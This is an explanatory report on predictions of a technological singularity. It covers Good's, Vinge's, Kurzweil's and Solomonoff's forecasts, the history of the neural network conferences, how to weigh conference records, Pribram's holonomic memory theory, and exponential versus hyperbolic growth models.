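# Singularity predictions by AI and neural network researchers: who made them, how they were received, and how to judge their record

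## What a singularity prediction is, and who the main figures are

The technological singularity is a predicted point after which smarter-than-human machines make further change too fast or too strange to foresee. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which a quantity becomes infinite and the usual equations no longer work. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer, had spoken of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, gave the word its present use in a 1983 opinion article and a 1993 paper. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

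The philosopher David Chalmers traces this history in *The Singularity* (2010) and finds that people use the word in several senses, from a loose one (rapid change with unpredictable results) to a strict one in which speed and intelligence become infinite. A prediction can be true in one sense and false in another, so anyone judging it has to separate the senses first.

### Three claims under one name

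Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gives the most useful classification of singularity predictions in an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He describes three schools of thought, each with a modest claim and a strong one.

*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. It holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so each decade brings more change than the one before, and people who judge the future by their own past will expect too little. In the strong version, this growth follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

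The *event horizon* is Vinge's idea. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity; without it he foresaw only a glut of technical riches. The strong version of the idea is that nobody can say what a mind much cleverer than any human will do, because predicting its choices would take equal intelligence. In the same way, a person would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

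The idea of an *intelligence explosion* goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

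Good's reasoning shows that a loop could exist, but not that it would run away. Suppose each improvement makes possible, on average, *k* further improvements of about the same size. A first improvement then yields 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements in all. If *k* is 0.9, the total is ten, after which progress stalls. If *k* is above 1, the total grows until physical limits stop it. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows once each fission sets off more than one other. Much of the later argument over the intelligence explosion is in effect about *k*, or whether improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them.

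In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, set out a related argument about speed alone. If computing speed doubles every two years of design work, and the designers run on the computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would have to happen in that time. Chalmers, who repeats the argument, points out that physical law rules out infinite speed, though machines could still become far faster than humans before reaching physical limits. He also notes that a machine can think faster without being more intelligent.

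More recently, Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a version of the loop in which AI improves only software, a version that also needs better chip designs, and one that needs automated chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a factory.

People can hold any one of the three claims and reject the others. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts that change accelerates, and even that superintelligent beings may come, but denies that their arrival would be a break in history. On a cosmic scale, he sees it as one more step towards complexity, no more important than earlier ones, which leaves little room for a horizon or for a runaway that overturns everything. Someone could accept only the horizon by thinking of superhuman minds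 as a weaker chess player thinks of Deep Blue. The player could not foresee Deep Blue's moves, but Deep Blue designed no successor, and its moves would have been just as hard to foresee had computers been improving slowly. Someone could accept only the explosion by expecting Good's loop to start in a laboratory after decades of stagnation, with no smooth curve leading up to it, while still thinking the outcome partly foreseeable. One contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* made a similar point about foresight, arguing that other species cope with humans using crude but serviceable models of human behaviour, and that humans might understand a few simple things about their successors in the same way.

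The modest versions of the three claims support one another, which is probably why popular accounts treat them as one, but the strong versions conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends the curve of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and describes the year 2099. The strong horizon claim implies that nobody can make that forecast, while the strong explosion claim implies that the curve will be far too low, because the designers will by then be working at the speed of transistors. So Kurzweil, Vinge and Good partly contradict each other, even when they are all cited for "the singularity".

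### What a singularity prediction is not

Two weaker claims are often mistaken for predictions of a singularity. One is that machines will reach the human level. *Human-level machine intelligence* means machines that can do what people do across most intellectual tasks, but the threshold varies between authors and each survey of researchers words it differently, so a predicted date means little without its definition. Chalmers sets the threshold at the average human. He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises: that AI will come, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He makes each premise conditional on no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention getting in the way.

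A prediction of human-level machines covers only the first premise. A researcher who expects machines to match people and then improve slowly for a century is not predicting a singularity. Good's machine had to surpass the cleverest people at everything, so one that only equals an average office worker would not fulfil his prediction.

The other weaker claim is that machines will be conscious. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a system could reproduce all of a brain's outward behaviour and still lack a mind. Chalmers disagrees with them, but he sets this dispute aside by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour. He argues that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had any experiences. Vinge was less careful to separate consciousness from intelligence. His first route to the singularity is the development of computers that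 are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, but an observer could check only their intelligence by watching what they do.

Vinge also thought that superhuman intelligence might come from large networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. Eden separates the machine route from enhancing humans and blames much of the confusion in public debate on people who mix the two. This report covers predictions about machines. A *singularity-style prediction* is any claim that machines will exceed human intelligence and then drive their own or all technical progress, whether or not its author uses the word "singularity".

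### Neural networks and the field around them

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), a survey of the field for the US Defense Department's research agency, illustrates this learning with a single unit that controls a lamp. The unit receives two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, multiplies each by a weight, and switches the lamp on if the sum passes a threshold. It should light the lamp only when *x*₁ + *x*₂ is greater than 0.5. On the first trial the lamp comes on even though the numbers add up to less than 0.5, so a teacher changes the weights and the threshold. The change is too large, and on the second trial the lamp stays off when it should be on. After another correction the unit gets the third and fourth trials right. It has learned, without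 anyone programming the rule, the line *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 0.5, which separates the inputs that should light the lamp from those that shouldn't. A single unit can learn only one straight boundary, but many units arranged in layers can learn very complicated ones. Today's large AI models are enormous networks of this kind.

The resemblance to the brain is loose, but it gave the field its name and some of its ambition. The same study estimated that the human cerebral cortex has about 100 billion neurons with roughly 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total. At about 100 signals a second per connection, its estimate came to 10¹⁶ operations a second, a capability it described as clearly beyond anything engineers could reconstruct. Such estimates later became important to forecasters, who compared them with the speed of computers to infer when machines would catch up.

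Neural network research is young as an organised community. In *Towards building a neural networks community*, a personal account, Stephen Grossberg (2010), one of the community's founders, recalls that a 1983 meeting in Arizona drew about 50 people, which was considered large. In June 1987, almost 2,000 people came to San Diego for the first International Conference on Neural Networks, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) sponsored with almost no programme budget. The IEEE's announcement lists Grossberg, John Hopfield, Teuvo Kohonen, Carver Mead and Bernard Widrow as plenary speakers. The advertised topics range from optical hardware to speech recognition, and none concerns machines becoming more intelligent than people.

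Grossberg used his lecture there to announce the International Neural Network Society (INNS), which gained 3,071 members in its first 14 months, from 38 countries and from fields ranging from biology to engineering. The enthusiasm also led to extravagant claims. Widrow, who directed the Lincoln Laboratory study, wrote in it that such claims cast "a dark shadow" over solid work. He thought the field attracted them because its scientists talked about modelling the brain and building machines with brain-like abilities. Bold predictions were a sensitive subject among neural network researchers well before most of them had heard of a singularity.

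INNS held its first meeting in Boston in 1988, so the field now had two annual conferences. According to the IEEE's Computational Intelligence Society, INNS and the IEEE agreed on 1 January 1989 to combine them as the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN). In 1991, Intelligence Newsletter's *INNS, IEEE to End Meet Agreement* reported that the IEEE's neural network council had voted to leave the arrangement after the 1993 meetings.

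In 1993 the field held at least three conferences with different sponsors. The IEEE held one in San Francisco alongside a conference on fuzzy systems, and Ruspini (1993) counted over 1,200 participants across the two. INNS ran a World Congress on Neural Networks in Portland. An IJCNN took place in Nagoya in October, and Shibata (1993), in *IJCNN-1993 Nagoya*, records that both the IEEE and INNS were still among its sponsors. INNS's *Past Neural Network Conference General Chairs* shows that the rivalry continued in 1994, when the World Congress met in San Diego and the IEEE conference met in Orlando.

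In September 1996, the INNS board dropped its plan for a meeting in Boston the next year and backed the IEEE's June 1997 conference in Houston instead. In a statement that Padgett (1996) sent to the field's mailing list in *WCNN Announcement*, Shun-ichi Amari attributed the decision to members' dissatisfaction with "two major, competing" meetings in North America and the hope of reuniting the community. The joint conference returned, and INNS's *International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN)* invited researchers to Maastricht for the 2026 edition. For anyone checking a talk from the mid-1990s, "the neural network conference" of a given year may be either of two events, each with its own proceedings.

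### Kurzweil, Thaler, Pribram and Stork

Four people with some tie to this field stand at the centre of the inquiry, and they did quite different things.

Ray Kurzweil, born in 1948, studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and became known as an inventor, above all for a machine that reads printed text aloud to blind people. He later developed speech recognition systems and music synthesizers. His connection to neural networks comes more from his work on pattern recognition, the problem behind most of those products, than from research papers on networks. He published forecasts of human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

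Stephen Thaler earned a doctorate in physics, worked at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas and founded his own firm, Imagination Engines, in St. Louis. He works mainly on neural networks, in particular the Creativity Machine, in which disturbing one network makes it produce new patterns and a second network selects the useful ones. His central claim was that creative machines already existed.

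Karl Pribram (1919–2015) trained as a neurosurgeon and spent much of his career at Stanford University studying how the brain perceives and remembers. He argued that the brain spreads a memory over many cells, somewhat as a hologram spreads an image over a whole plate, and in 1993 he edited *Rethinking Neural Networks*. None of this is a forecast about machines, and he belongs among the people who predicted a singularity only if someone finds a text in which he predicted one.

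David Stork, a physicist by training, worked for many years on pattern recognition at the California laboratory of the electronics company Ricoh. He co-wrote the second edition of the textbook *Pattern Classification* and, with Babak Hassibi, published a method for removing unneeded connections from a trained neural network. He is included here mainly because he edited *HAL's Legacy* (1997), in which specialists compared the thinking computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* with what real machines could do.

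Judging people with such different roles has to start with the record of who said what, in which year, and in what words, since no one can be held to a claim that exists only in other people's summaries. The reasoning comes next, because a date derived from a trend can fail in ways that a plain guess can't. The reception among researchers then shows which steps in that reasoning specialists doubted before they knew the outcome. Scoring comes last, and it works only for claims that include a date and describe what an observer should see then.

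## Finding out what was said at neural network conferences

Unlike a forecast in a book, a forecast in a conference talk survives only if someone wrote it down. That person may have been the speaker, an organiser planning the meeting months ahead, or a journalist who quoted only a sentence or two. A claim that a researcher predicted the singularity at a neural network congress is therefore only as reliable as the document that supports it.

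### What each kind of record can prove

The best evidence of what a speaker predicted at a conference is a paper in the proceedings, followed in order by the printed programme, a report by someone who was there, a notice on a mailing list and the speaker's own later account. But a witness's report is better than the programme for establishing whether the talk took place, because invited speakers sometimes cancel.

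A proceedings paper records what the author wrote and in what year, but it doesn't prove that the author said it at the conference. It is also weaker evidence of expert approval than outsiders tend to assume. The call for papers in INNS's *World Congress on Neural Networks 1994 (WCNN '94)* let each member of the society designate one paper for automatic acceptance, so a bold claim in those volumes may have been printed without critical review. Researchers could also present work that a journal had already accepted as a poster, in which case only a one-page abstract went into the proceedings.

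A conference programme proves only that organisers planned a talk with a given title at a given time. Paul Werbos of the US National Science Foundation, who chaired the 1994 congress, scheduled himself to give a plenary called "Brain-Like Intelligence in Artificial Models: How Do We Really Get There?" The title would fit either a timetable for human-level machines or a technical talk about control systems, and nobody can tell which it was without the text.

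An invitation to give a plenary is evidence of the speaker's standing. Organisers choose the speaker, often before the talk exists, and provide an hour in front of the whole congress, usually without a referee having read the talk. In San Diego in 1994, the six plenaries ran from six to eight on three evenings. At least one specialist reviewed the argument in a refereed paper before it was accepted, but the author may have presented it to only twenty people in a side room. A prediction's appearance in either a plenary or a refereed paper does not show that the field believed it.

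Mailing-list messages are especially useful for establishing when something was said. Neural network researchers wrote to one another on the Connectionists list, which ran through computers at Carnegie Mellon University. Each machine that handled a message stamped it with the time, so backdating a prediction by a year would take some effort. For example, a message from the Lehigh University account mhb0 (1995) left Lehigh just after 4 p.m. on 11 June 1995, went through Carnegie Mellon that evening and got its last stamp the same night.

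A notice sent before a meeting shows only what was planned, and the one for 1994 still listed several speakers as "to be determined". A message sent afterwards can be nearly as good as a journalist's report. *Summary of panel discussion at IJCNN'2000* (2000), for example, names all nine members of a panel in Como on whether people can extract rules from a trained network. Some mailing-list debates were later published. In August 1998 Dave Touretzky asked the Connectionists list whether "connectionist symbol processing", the attempt to make networks handle symbols as logic does, was dead. Blank, Coltheart and colleagues later published the exchange, which had 23 contributors, in *Connectionist Symbol Processing*. Kurzweil, Thaler, Pribram and Stork are not among the panellists or the contributors.

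The speaker's own account comes last because the speaker chooses what to include, often years later, and has a reputation to protect. It is still the best guide to where to start searching.

### The meetings from 1994 to 2001

The notice for the 1994 World Congress names the plenary speakers and dozens of others giving invited talks or short courses, and the four men are not among them. The organisers came close to the subject with a session on "Mind, Brain and Consciousness", for which they promised an assessment of how far the field was from a machine that sees the world as people do. Papers from the session are in the first volume of the published proceedings, Routledge's *World Congress on Neural Networks 1994 International Neural Network Society Annual Meeting*, along with the plenaries. In *Optimization*, a chapter on consciousness, Werbos recalls that neuroscientists at the congress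 used the word for how a person becomes conscious of a stimulus, which is a much narrower question than whether machines will overtake people.

The evidence for the next two congresses comes from speakers. Pribram's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists the 1995 World Congress in Washington, a paper in its proceedings, and an invited lecture at the 1996 congress in San Diego. It has no entry for the 1994 congress, which agrees with the organisers' notice. The CV's last entries date from 2000, although the online copy is more recent.

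A search for "IJCNN" alone could miss Pribram's plenary talk at the 1997 meeting in Houston, because the meeting is listed under different names. Pribram calls it "ICNN", while INNS's later list of conferences calls it IJCNN '97. Intelligent Systems Report's *Challenges for the computational intelligence field* (1998) dates the revival of IJCNN to the 1998 meeting in Anchorage.

The same newsletter gives the fullest account of the Anchorage meeting, the 1998 World Congress on Computational Intelligence, which drew more than 1,000 people. Paul Keller, of Battelle's Pacific Northwest Laboratory, described neural networks as a field in its infancy, with toy applications, simple models that had little to do with biology, and programs that ran on ordinary serial computers. He wanted his colleagues to offer hope rather than hype. Włodzisław Duch, from Nicolaus Copernicus University in Poland, asked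 them to produce "something useful", such as a network that could handle natural language or reasoning, but he also praised a Japanese project that aimed to build an artificial brain by 2001.

The nearest thing to a singularity forecast in the coverage of these meetings is a prediction that personal computers will approach the raw processing power of the human brain in 30 to 40 years, between 2028 and 2038, if Moore's law holds (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). It appears between two of Keller's remarks, without quotation marks or a named speaker, so Keller may have said it or the reporter may have added it. The prediction is also only about hardware, and the newsletter follows it with an unanswered question about how computers will then rival humans. The account of a talk by Hans-Paul Schwefel, on programs that improve by variation and selection, ends with another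 unattributed suggestion, that self-adapting code might solve nearly any specific problem in ten years. Crediting the first prediction to Keller or the second to Schwefel would be a guess.

IJCNN met in Washington from 10 to 16 July 1999, according to *IJCNN 1999* (1999) on dblp, the standard index of its papers. Russo, in *Symposium Explores Paradigm Shifts in Cognitive Modeling*, reported on a symposium there at which neurobiologists, psychologists and engineers tried to explain the brain by the behaviour of groups of neurons. Yan Yufik, one of its organisers, argued that research on molecules in individual cells can't show how a human nervous system differs from a fish's. The contributed papers had more practical aims. rankdblp, a mirror of the index, lists papers on a network that coaches clarinet players on their tone and another that guesses which language a surname comes from. Its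 alphabetical list, from the beginning to "An", includes no papers by any of the four men and no titles about machines overtaking people.

The gloomiest report came from the 2001 meeting, which was again held in Washington, on 15–19 July (IEEE, *International joint conference on neural networks*, 2001). In August the magazine Technology Review described one of the meeting's sessions in *Still Waiting on Neural Nets* (2001). Researchers there said that the technology had to connect with current brain research. Jim Olds, who directed the Krasnow Institute for Advanced Study at George Mason University, said that computer scientists were relying on information about brain function that was some 30 years old. The proposed remedy was "neuroinformatics", the use of information technology to understand the brain better.

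These points come from a three-sentence summary on Kurzweil's website. It is good evidence of what Olds complained about, but it tells us little about what the other researchers, who presented several hundred papers, thought that week. Some outsiders shared the disappointment. A few days earlier, a blogger had written in Techdirt's *Neuroinformatics* (2001) that despite the hype, not very much ever came from neural nets. A reader objected that networks were already catching credit-card fraud and clearing up international telephone calls. He thought the fair complaint was that they had not produced a conscious machine. Two years earlier, Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes computers that exceed human intelligence, had reached the bestseller lists. The public was hearing much bolder claims about thinking machines than the researchers in that session were prepared to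 make.

### Thaler's company history as a test case

Thaler's company, Imagination Engines, keeps a chronology of his work, *IEI History*, on its website. According to the entry for 15 September 1996, he presented three papers at the World Congress in San Diego, including "Is Neuronal Chaos the Source of Stream of Consciousness?" This is about as good as self-reported evidence gets, because the entry gives a meeting, place, date and title that readers can check. INNS's list confirms that a World Congress met in San Diego that year, with David Casasent as general chair, and readers can look for the papers in the proceedings.

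A later entry has a more serious dating problem. Under January 1997, the company describes a New Scientist cover story about the Creativity Machine, but the reference at the end of the entry is to the issue of 20 January 1996, volume 149, pages 22 to 26. The reference is more trustworthy than the heading. A reader can check a volume and page number in a library, and whoever wrote the entry probably copied them from the magazine or a database, whereas a heading can come from memory. The company titled the entry "New Scientist Magazine Responds", and the 1997 date makes the cover story look like a reaction to the San Diego papers. If the reference is right, the story came out eight months before them.

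The page also has an entry for July 1996 after the one for September, and it gives the first name of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known researchers in the field, as "George". These errors are probably due to carelessness rather than bad faith, since somebody seems to have assembled the page later and not checked it. The page is useful as an index of things to look up, but any date taken from it needs a second source.

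The company's description of three papers from a 1996 symposium in Dayton as "ground breaking" is advertising. Its entry about a 1997 talk to the National Materials Advisory Board is more believable, because it records that most of the audience did not accept that machines could do science on their own, and people seldom invent a sceptical audience for themselves.

### Pribram's theory

Pribram was closer to the neural network community than his training as a neurosurgeon suggests. Besides the talks of 1995 to 1997, he lists a leadership award from INNS and a 1996 meeting of its Board of Governors that he joined by telephone. The community's interest was in his account of memory.

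The theory started from a puzzling result found by Karl Lashley, with whom Pribram worked at the Yerkes Laboratories in Florida in the 1940s. Lashley had removed pieces of cortex from rats that had learned a maze. The more he removed, the worse they remembered it, but it hardly mattered where he cut.

A piece of a broken hologram can similarly produce the whole image, only less sharply. To make a hologram, a physicist splits a laser beam, bounces one half off an object onto a photographic plate, and sends the other half straight to the plate, which records the interference pattern where the two halves meet. Each piece holds the whole image because every part of the plate receives light from every part of the object. Pribram proposed in the 1960s that waves of electrical activity in the brain also form interference patterns, and that these patterns store memories.

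The mathematical tool here is the Fourier transform, which rewrites a pattern *f*(*x*) as a sum of waves. The strength of the wave with frequency *k* is

*F*(*k*) = ∫ *f*(*x*) e^(−2πi*kx*) d*x*.

The integral runs over every *x*, so each value *F*(*k*) depends on every point of the original pattern. Losing some of these values slightly degrades the whole picture rather than removing a particular piece, which is roughly what happened to the memories of Lashley's rats.

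A pure wave goes on for ever, though, and a cell in the visual system responds only to a small patch of the scene. So Pribram turned to a function that Dennis Gabor, soon to be the inventor of holography, had studied in 1946. It is a wave under a bell-shaped curve:

*g*(*x*) = e^(−*x*²/2σ²) cos(2π*kx*).

Here σ sets the width of the patch and *k* the frequency of the wave inside it. Narrowing the patch makes its position more precise but its frequency less precise. Gabor showed that signals with this bell-shaped envelope give the best possible tradeoff between the two. Pribram used the word "holonomic" for a brain that works with many overlapping local patches of this kind rather than one large hologram. He located the process in the fine branches where nerve cells connect, and one of his 1994 papers is titled "Synapses not neurons as computational elements".

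Neuroscientists now commonly accept that the brain spreads a memory over many cells, but they have not accepted the rest of Pribram's theory. Werbos treated distributed memory as settled in the 1990s and used the word "holographic", in quotation marks. Artificial neural networks also spread what they learn over many connections, but without any interference patterns, so distributed memory only weakly supports Pribram's mechanism.

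Gabor functions have done better. In 1987 Judson Jones and Larry Palmer measured cells in the visual cortex of cats and found that these functions described most of the responses well. Engineers also adopted them, and one IJCNN 1999 paper is about generating Gabor-like filters automatically. But this success concerns how the brain analyses an image in the first stages of vision, and is little evidence of where it stores memories.

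Most researchers think memories are stored as changed connections within particular groups of cells. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues labelled the cells that were active while mice learned to fear a box. When they used light to switch those cells on in a different, harmless box, the mice froze. Activating the labelled cells was enough to bring the fear back, and this can be explained without an interference pattern. Pribram's later papers with Mari Jibu, Kunio Yasue and others, which proposed quantum effects inside nerve cells, have met even more doubt, mainly because a warm, wet brain should destroy such effects before a nerve cell could use them.

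### What Pribram said about computers and minds

In 1989 Pribram took up a chair at Radford University in Virginia. From 1992 he held a series of conferences there for brain scientists, physicists and neural network researchers. The resulting volumes included *Rethinking Neural Networks* (1993), *Origins* (1994) and *Learning as Self-Organization* (1996). Werbos contributed to the first, whose subtitle, *Quantum Fields and Biological Data*, reflects its argument that people who built artificial networks had copied too simple a picture of the brain and should look again at the biology. Keller made a similar argument, without the quantum fields, to the congress in Anchorage, as did Olds in Washington.

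Pribram had been comparing minds with computers since *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), which he wrote with George Miller and Eugene Galanter. In that book, a plan guides a person's behaviour much as a program guides a computer. A man hammering a nail checks whether it is flush with the wood, strikes it if it isn't, and repeats this until it is. In 1981 he published "The brain, the telephone, the thermostat, the computer, and the hologram", whose title lists the computer as one analogy among several. The 1994 paper on synapses is subtitled "how to reconcile real and artificial computing", so he evidently saw a gap between the two and thought it could be closed.

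These comparisons between minds and programs are claims about how minds work, not predictions. They would be just as true or false if computers had stopped improving in 1960.

Other places to look for a forecast are the items in his curriculum vitae with titles about the future: a chapter called "The brain" in *Millennium: Glimpses into the 21st century* (1981), a contribution to a 1985 volume on evolution and the future of humankind, and a 1993 seminar he attended in St Petersburg on "Visions of the Future". But no title in his lists of books, papers and talks contains a date for intelligent machines, or a claim that machines will surpass people and take over technical progress. On that evidence he does not belong among those who predicted a singularity, though this judgment rests only on titles, and a paragraph in the *Millennium* chapter could change it.

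### Whether the four appeared together

No programme has come to light that brings Kurzweil, Thaler, Pribram and Stork together. The available records place them as follows.

| Meeting | Record | Which of the four it places there |
|---|---|---|
| World Congress 1994, San Diego | Advance notice from INNS | None |
| World Congress 1995, Washington | Pribram's list of talks and papers | Pribram |
| World Congress 1996, San Diego | Pribram's list; chronology from Imagination Engines | Pribram (invited lecture), Thaler (three papers) |
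| ICNN 1997, Houston | Pribram's list | Pribram (plenary) |
| World Congress on Computational Intelligence 1998, Anchorage | Intelligent Systems Report | None |
| IJCNN 1999, Washington | Russo on the symposium; paper titles up to "An" in rankdblp | None |
| IJCNN 2001, Washington | Summary of Technology Review | None |

The 1996 congress is the closest match. Pribram and Thaler each say, in unrelated documents, that they were in San Diego that year, so both probably attended. Neither mentions the other, and they may have spoken on different days. Such coincidences are easy to find among people who give many talks. For example, both men also list a 1998 talk at Wright State University in Ohio, at separate events.

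Kurzweil is harder to place at these conferences. The lectures listed in his *Curriculum Vitae* include a 1993 keynote to the Association for Computing Machinery on "The Emergence of True Machine Intelligence in the Twenty-First Century", but nothing at a World Congress on Neural Networks or an IJCNN. The list proves little about 2001, since he calls it a selection and covers 2000 to 2004 in one entry that ends with "many others". He does have a link to Stork, since he contributed a chapter to Stork's *HAL's Legacy*, and in 1997 he sat on a panel at the University of Illinois to mark the birthday of HAL, the computer in the film. His link to Thaler is weaker. Imagination Engines quotes praise for Thaler's systems from Kurzweil's website in 2006, without an author's name, so the praise may not be Kurzweil's own.

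Stork did publish in the field, including a trimming method with Hassibi in the proceedings of the IEEE's San Francisco conference in 1993. But that is a technical paper from the wrong meeting for this purpose, and he does not appear in any of the records in the table.

A joint session may still be listed in the printed programmes of the 1995 and 1996 World Congresses, the Anchorage meeting or the two Washington meetings, or mentioned in the Connectionists archive for those years. The 1999 programme is the best place to start, because its symposium on groups of neurons was close to Pribram's own subject and his list of talks stops early that year.

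## Dated predictions by AI researchers from Good to Legg

Six other researchers published dated predictions in print or online: I. J. Good, Ray Solomonoff, Vernor Vinge, Hugo de Garis, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Shane Legg. Their wording is easier to establish than that of remarks made at a congress. The dates range from 1978 to late this century, and the events they expected also vary widely.

### Good's two dates

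Good had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. People usually cite his 1965 paper, but he had already named a year in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), a short chapter for an anthology of scientific speculation. He guessed that intelligent machines would set off an "explosive" development of science in 1978, by which he meant far faster than any science had moved before.

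Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors were human for only about the last million. Good concluded from this that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then reach a baby's level at many times the expense, he thought, and Newton's for a small percentage more. They would educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

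This argument works only if intelligence keeps growing with the size of the machine. Good raised the main doubt himself in a note: a brain above a certain size might be too hard to organise, as a business can be. He preferred other explanations of why people are not cleverer, such as that a bigger head would make them top-heavy. He counted the neurons in the cortex to estimate what the machine would cost, but the chapter gives no basis for the year 1978, which he offered only "for what it is worth". He also accepted that machines might get no further than translation, information retrieval and uninspired poetry, though he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

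In 1965 Good gave a probability instead of a single year. He called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, in a sentence that Vinge later quoted. This is compatible with his earlier guess of 1978, since anyone with that best guess would probably put the chance by 2000 above a half, but it is a much safer prediction. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces Good's note that his paper grew out of talks in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at the IEEE's artificial intelligence sessions in January 1963, so engineers heard some version of it early.

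Good also tied his prediction to neural networks. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and most of the paper develops a theory of how groups of brain cells work together. The idea of an intelligence explosion predates the paper. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates it to a paper Good wrote in 1959, and Good's 1962 notes refer to a page in a 1951 statistical journal.

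### Exponential growth and a true singularity

Good gave no equation for his intelligence explosion. Whether machines designing better machines would lead to a singularity in the mathematical sense depends on how the rate of improvement changes with the level of intelligence already reached.

Let *x* be the capability of the machines and *x*₀ its value at the start. If the rate of improvement is proportional to *x*, then

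d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, so *x* = *x*₀e^(*kt*).

This is exponential growth. It becomes very large, but it is finite at every date, and the time it takes to double never changes.

If the rate is proportional to the square of *x*, the result is different. This can happen when better machines are both more numerous and individually faster at research. Dividing d*x*/d*t* = *kx*² by *x*² and integrating gives 1/*x*₀ − 1/*x* = *kt*, and therefore

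*x* = *x*₀/(1 − *kx*₀*t*).

The bottom of the fraction reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*kx*₀), and there *x* becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

With *x*₀ = 1 and *k* = 0.1 a year, the exponential curve reaches about 2.5 after nine years and the hyperbolic curve reaches 10. After 9.9 years they reach about 2.7 and 100. At ten years the exponential curve is still at about 2.7, and the hyperbolic curve has no finite value. The hyperbolic curve takes five years to double the first time, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

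Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that many proponents of a singularity argue only for exponential growth, which contains no singularity. He adds that whether growth in intelligence looks exponential depends on the scale, because the same curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A logarithmic scale does not remove the singularity from the hyperbolic curve, whose logarithm also goes to infinity at the same date.

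### Solomonoff's infinity point

Of the six authors, only Solomonoff wrote down and solved a growth model for AI, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The series of shrinking intervals that Chalmers repeats is a simpler, related model that does not appear in the paper.

Solomonoff let *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community as 1. He let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and *R* the yearly spending on artificial researchers. His two equations are

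d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

The first says that money buys more artificial researchers as computers get cheaper. The second says that computers get cheaper in proportion to the number of researchers. He set *A* at 0.173, so that the human community alone would double computing power per dollar every four years, as he thought it was then doing. Together the equations give

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

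The *c*² makes the growth hyperbolic, and for any positive *R* the community becomes infinite at a finite date.

His argument depends on the second equation's assumptions that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate at which computers improve, however good the computers already are, and that machines count as researchers. If only people did the research, *c* would stay at 1 in that equation, and computing power per dollar would grow exponentially forever without becoming infinite.

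To find a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving prices would bring that down to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year would then add the equivalent of a tenth of that community, so *R* is 0.1, and the solution reaches its "infinity point" about 11 years later. Counting 40 years and then 11 from 1985 gives a date of about 2036, though Solomonoff didn't print a calendar year.

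This calculation assumes the software exists. Solomonoff regarded a general theory of problem solving as the critical bottleneck and thought it might take 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. He allowed five or ten more years for machines that can read English and work usefully on their own improvement, a few more for human-level problem solving in several fields, and about ten more for enough copies to equal the computer science community. The editor of the online transcription adds up these steps and gets 2022–2076 for machines well beyond that community's ability. Almost all of that range comes from the uncertainty about when a general theory would be found, which Solomonoff's equations do not cover.

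Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, and claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. Even that claim relies on his equations holding nearly to the end. With *R* at 0.1, the community takes almost ten years to grow tenfold and about one more to reach a hundred times its original size, some six weeks before the infinity. If the equations failed a year earlier, the growth would be only about tenfold.

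Diminishing returns can remove the infinity. Suppose every doubling of computing power per dollar makes further progress twice as hard, so that the second equation becomes d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*/*x*. Then d*x*/d*t* = *Ac*, the squared term disappears, and growth is only exponential. With the same starting point and spending, the community grows to about 3.8 times its original size in 11 years. Walsh gives a harsher case, in which each improvement is half as large as the last and intelligence never more than doubles.

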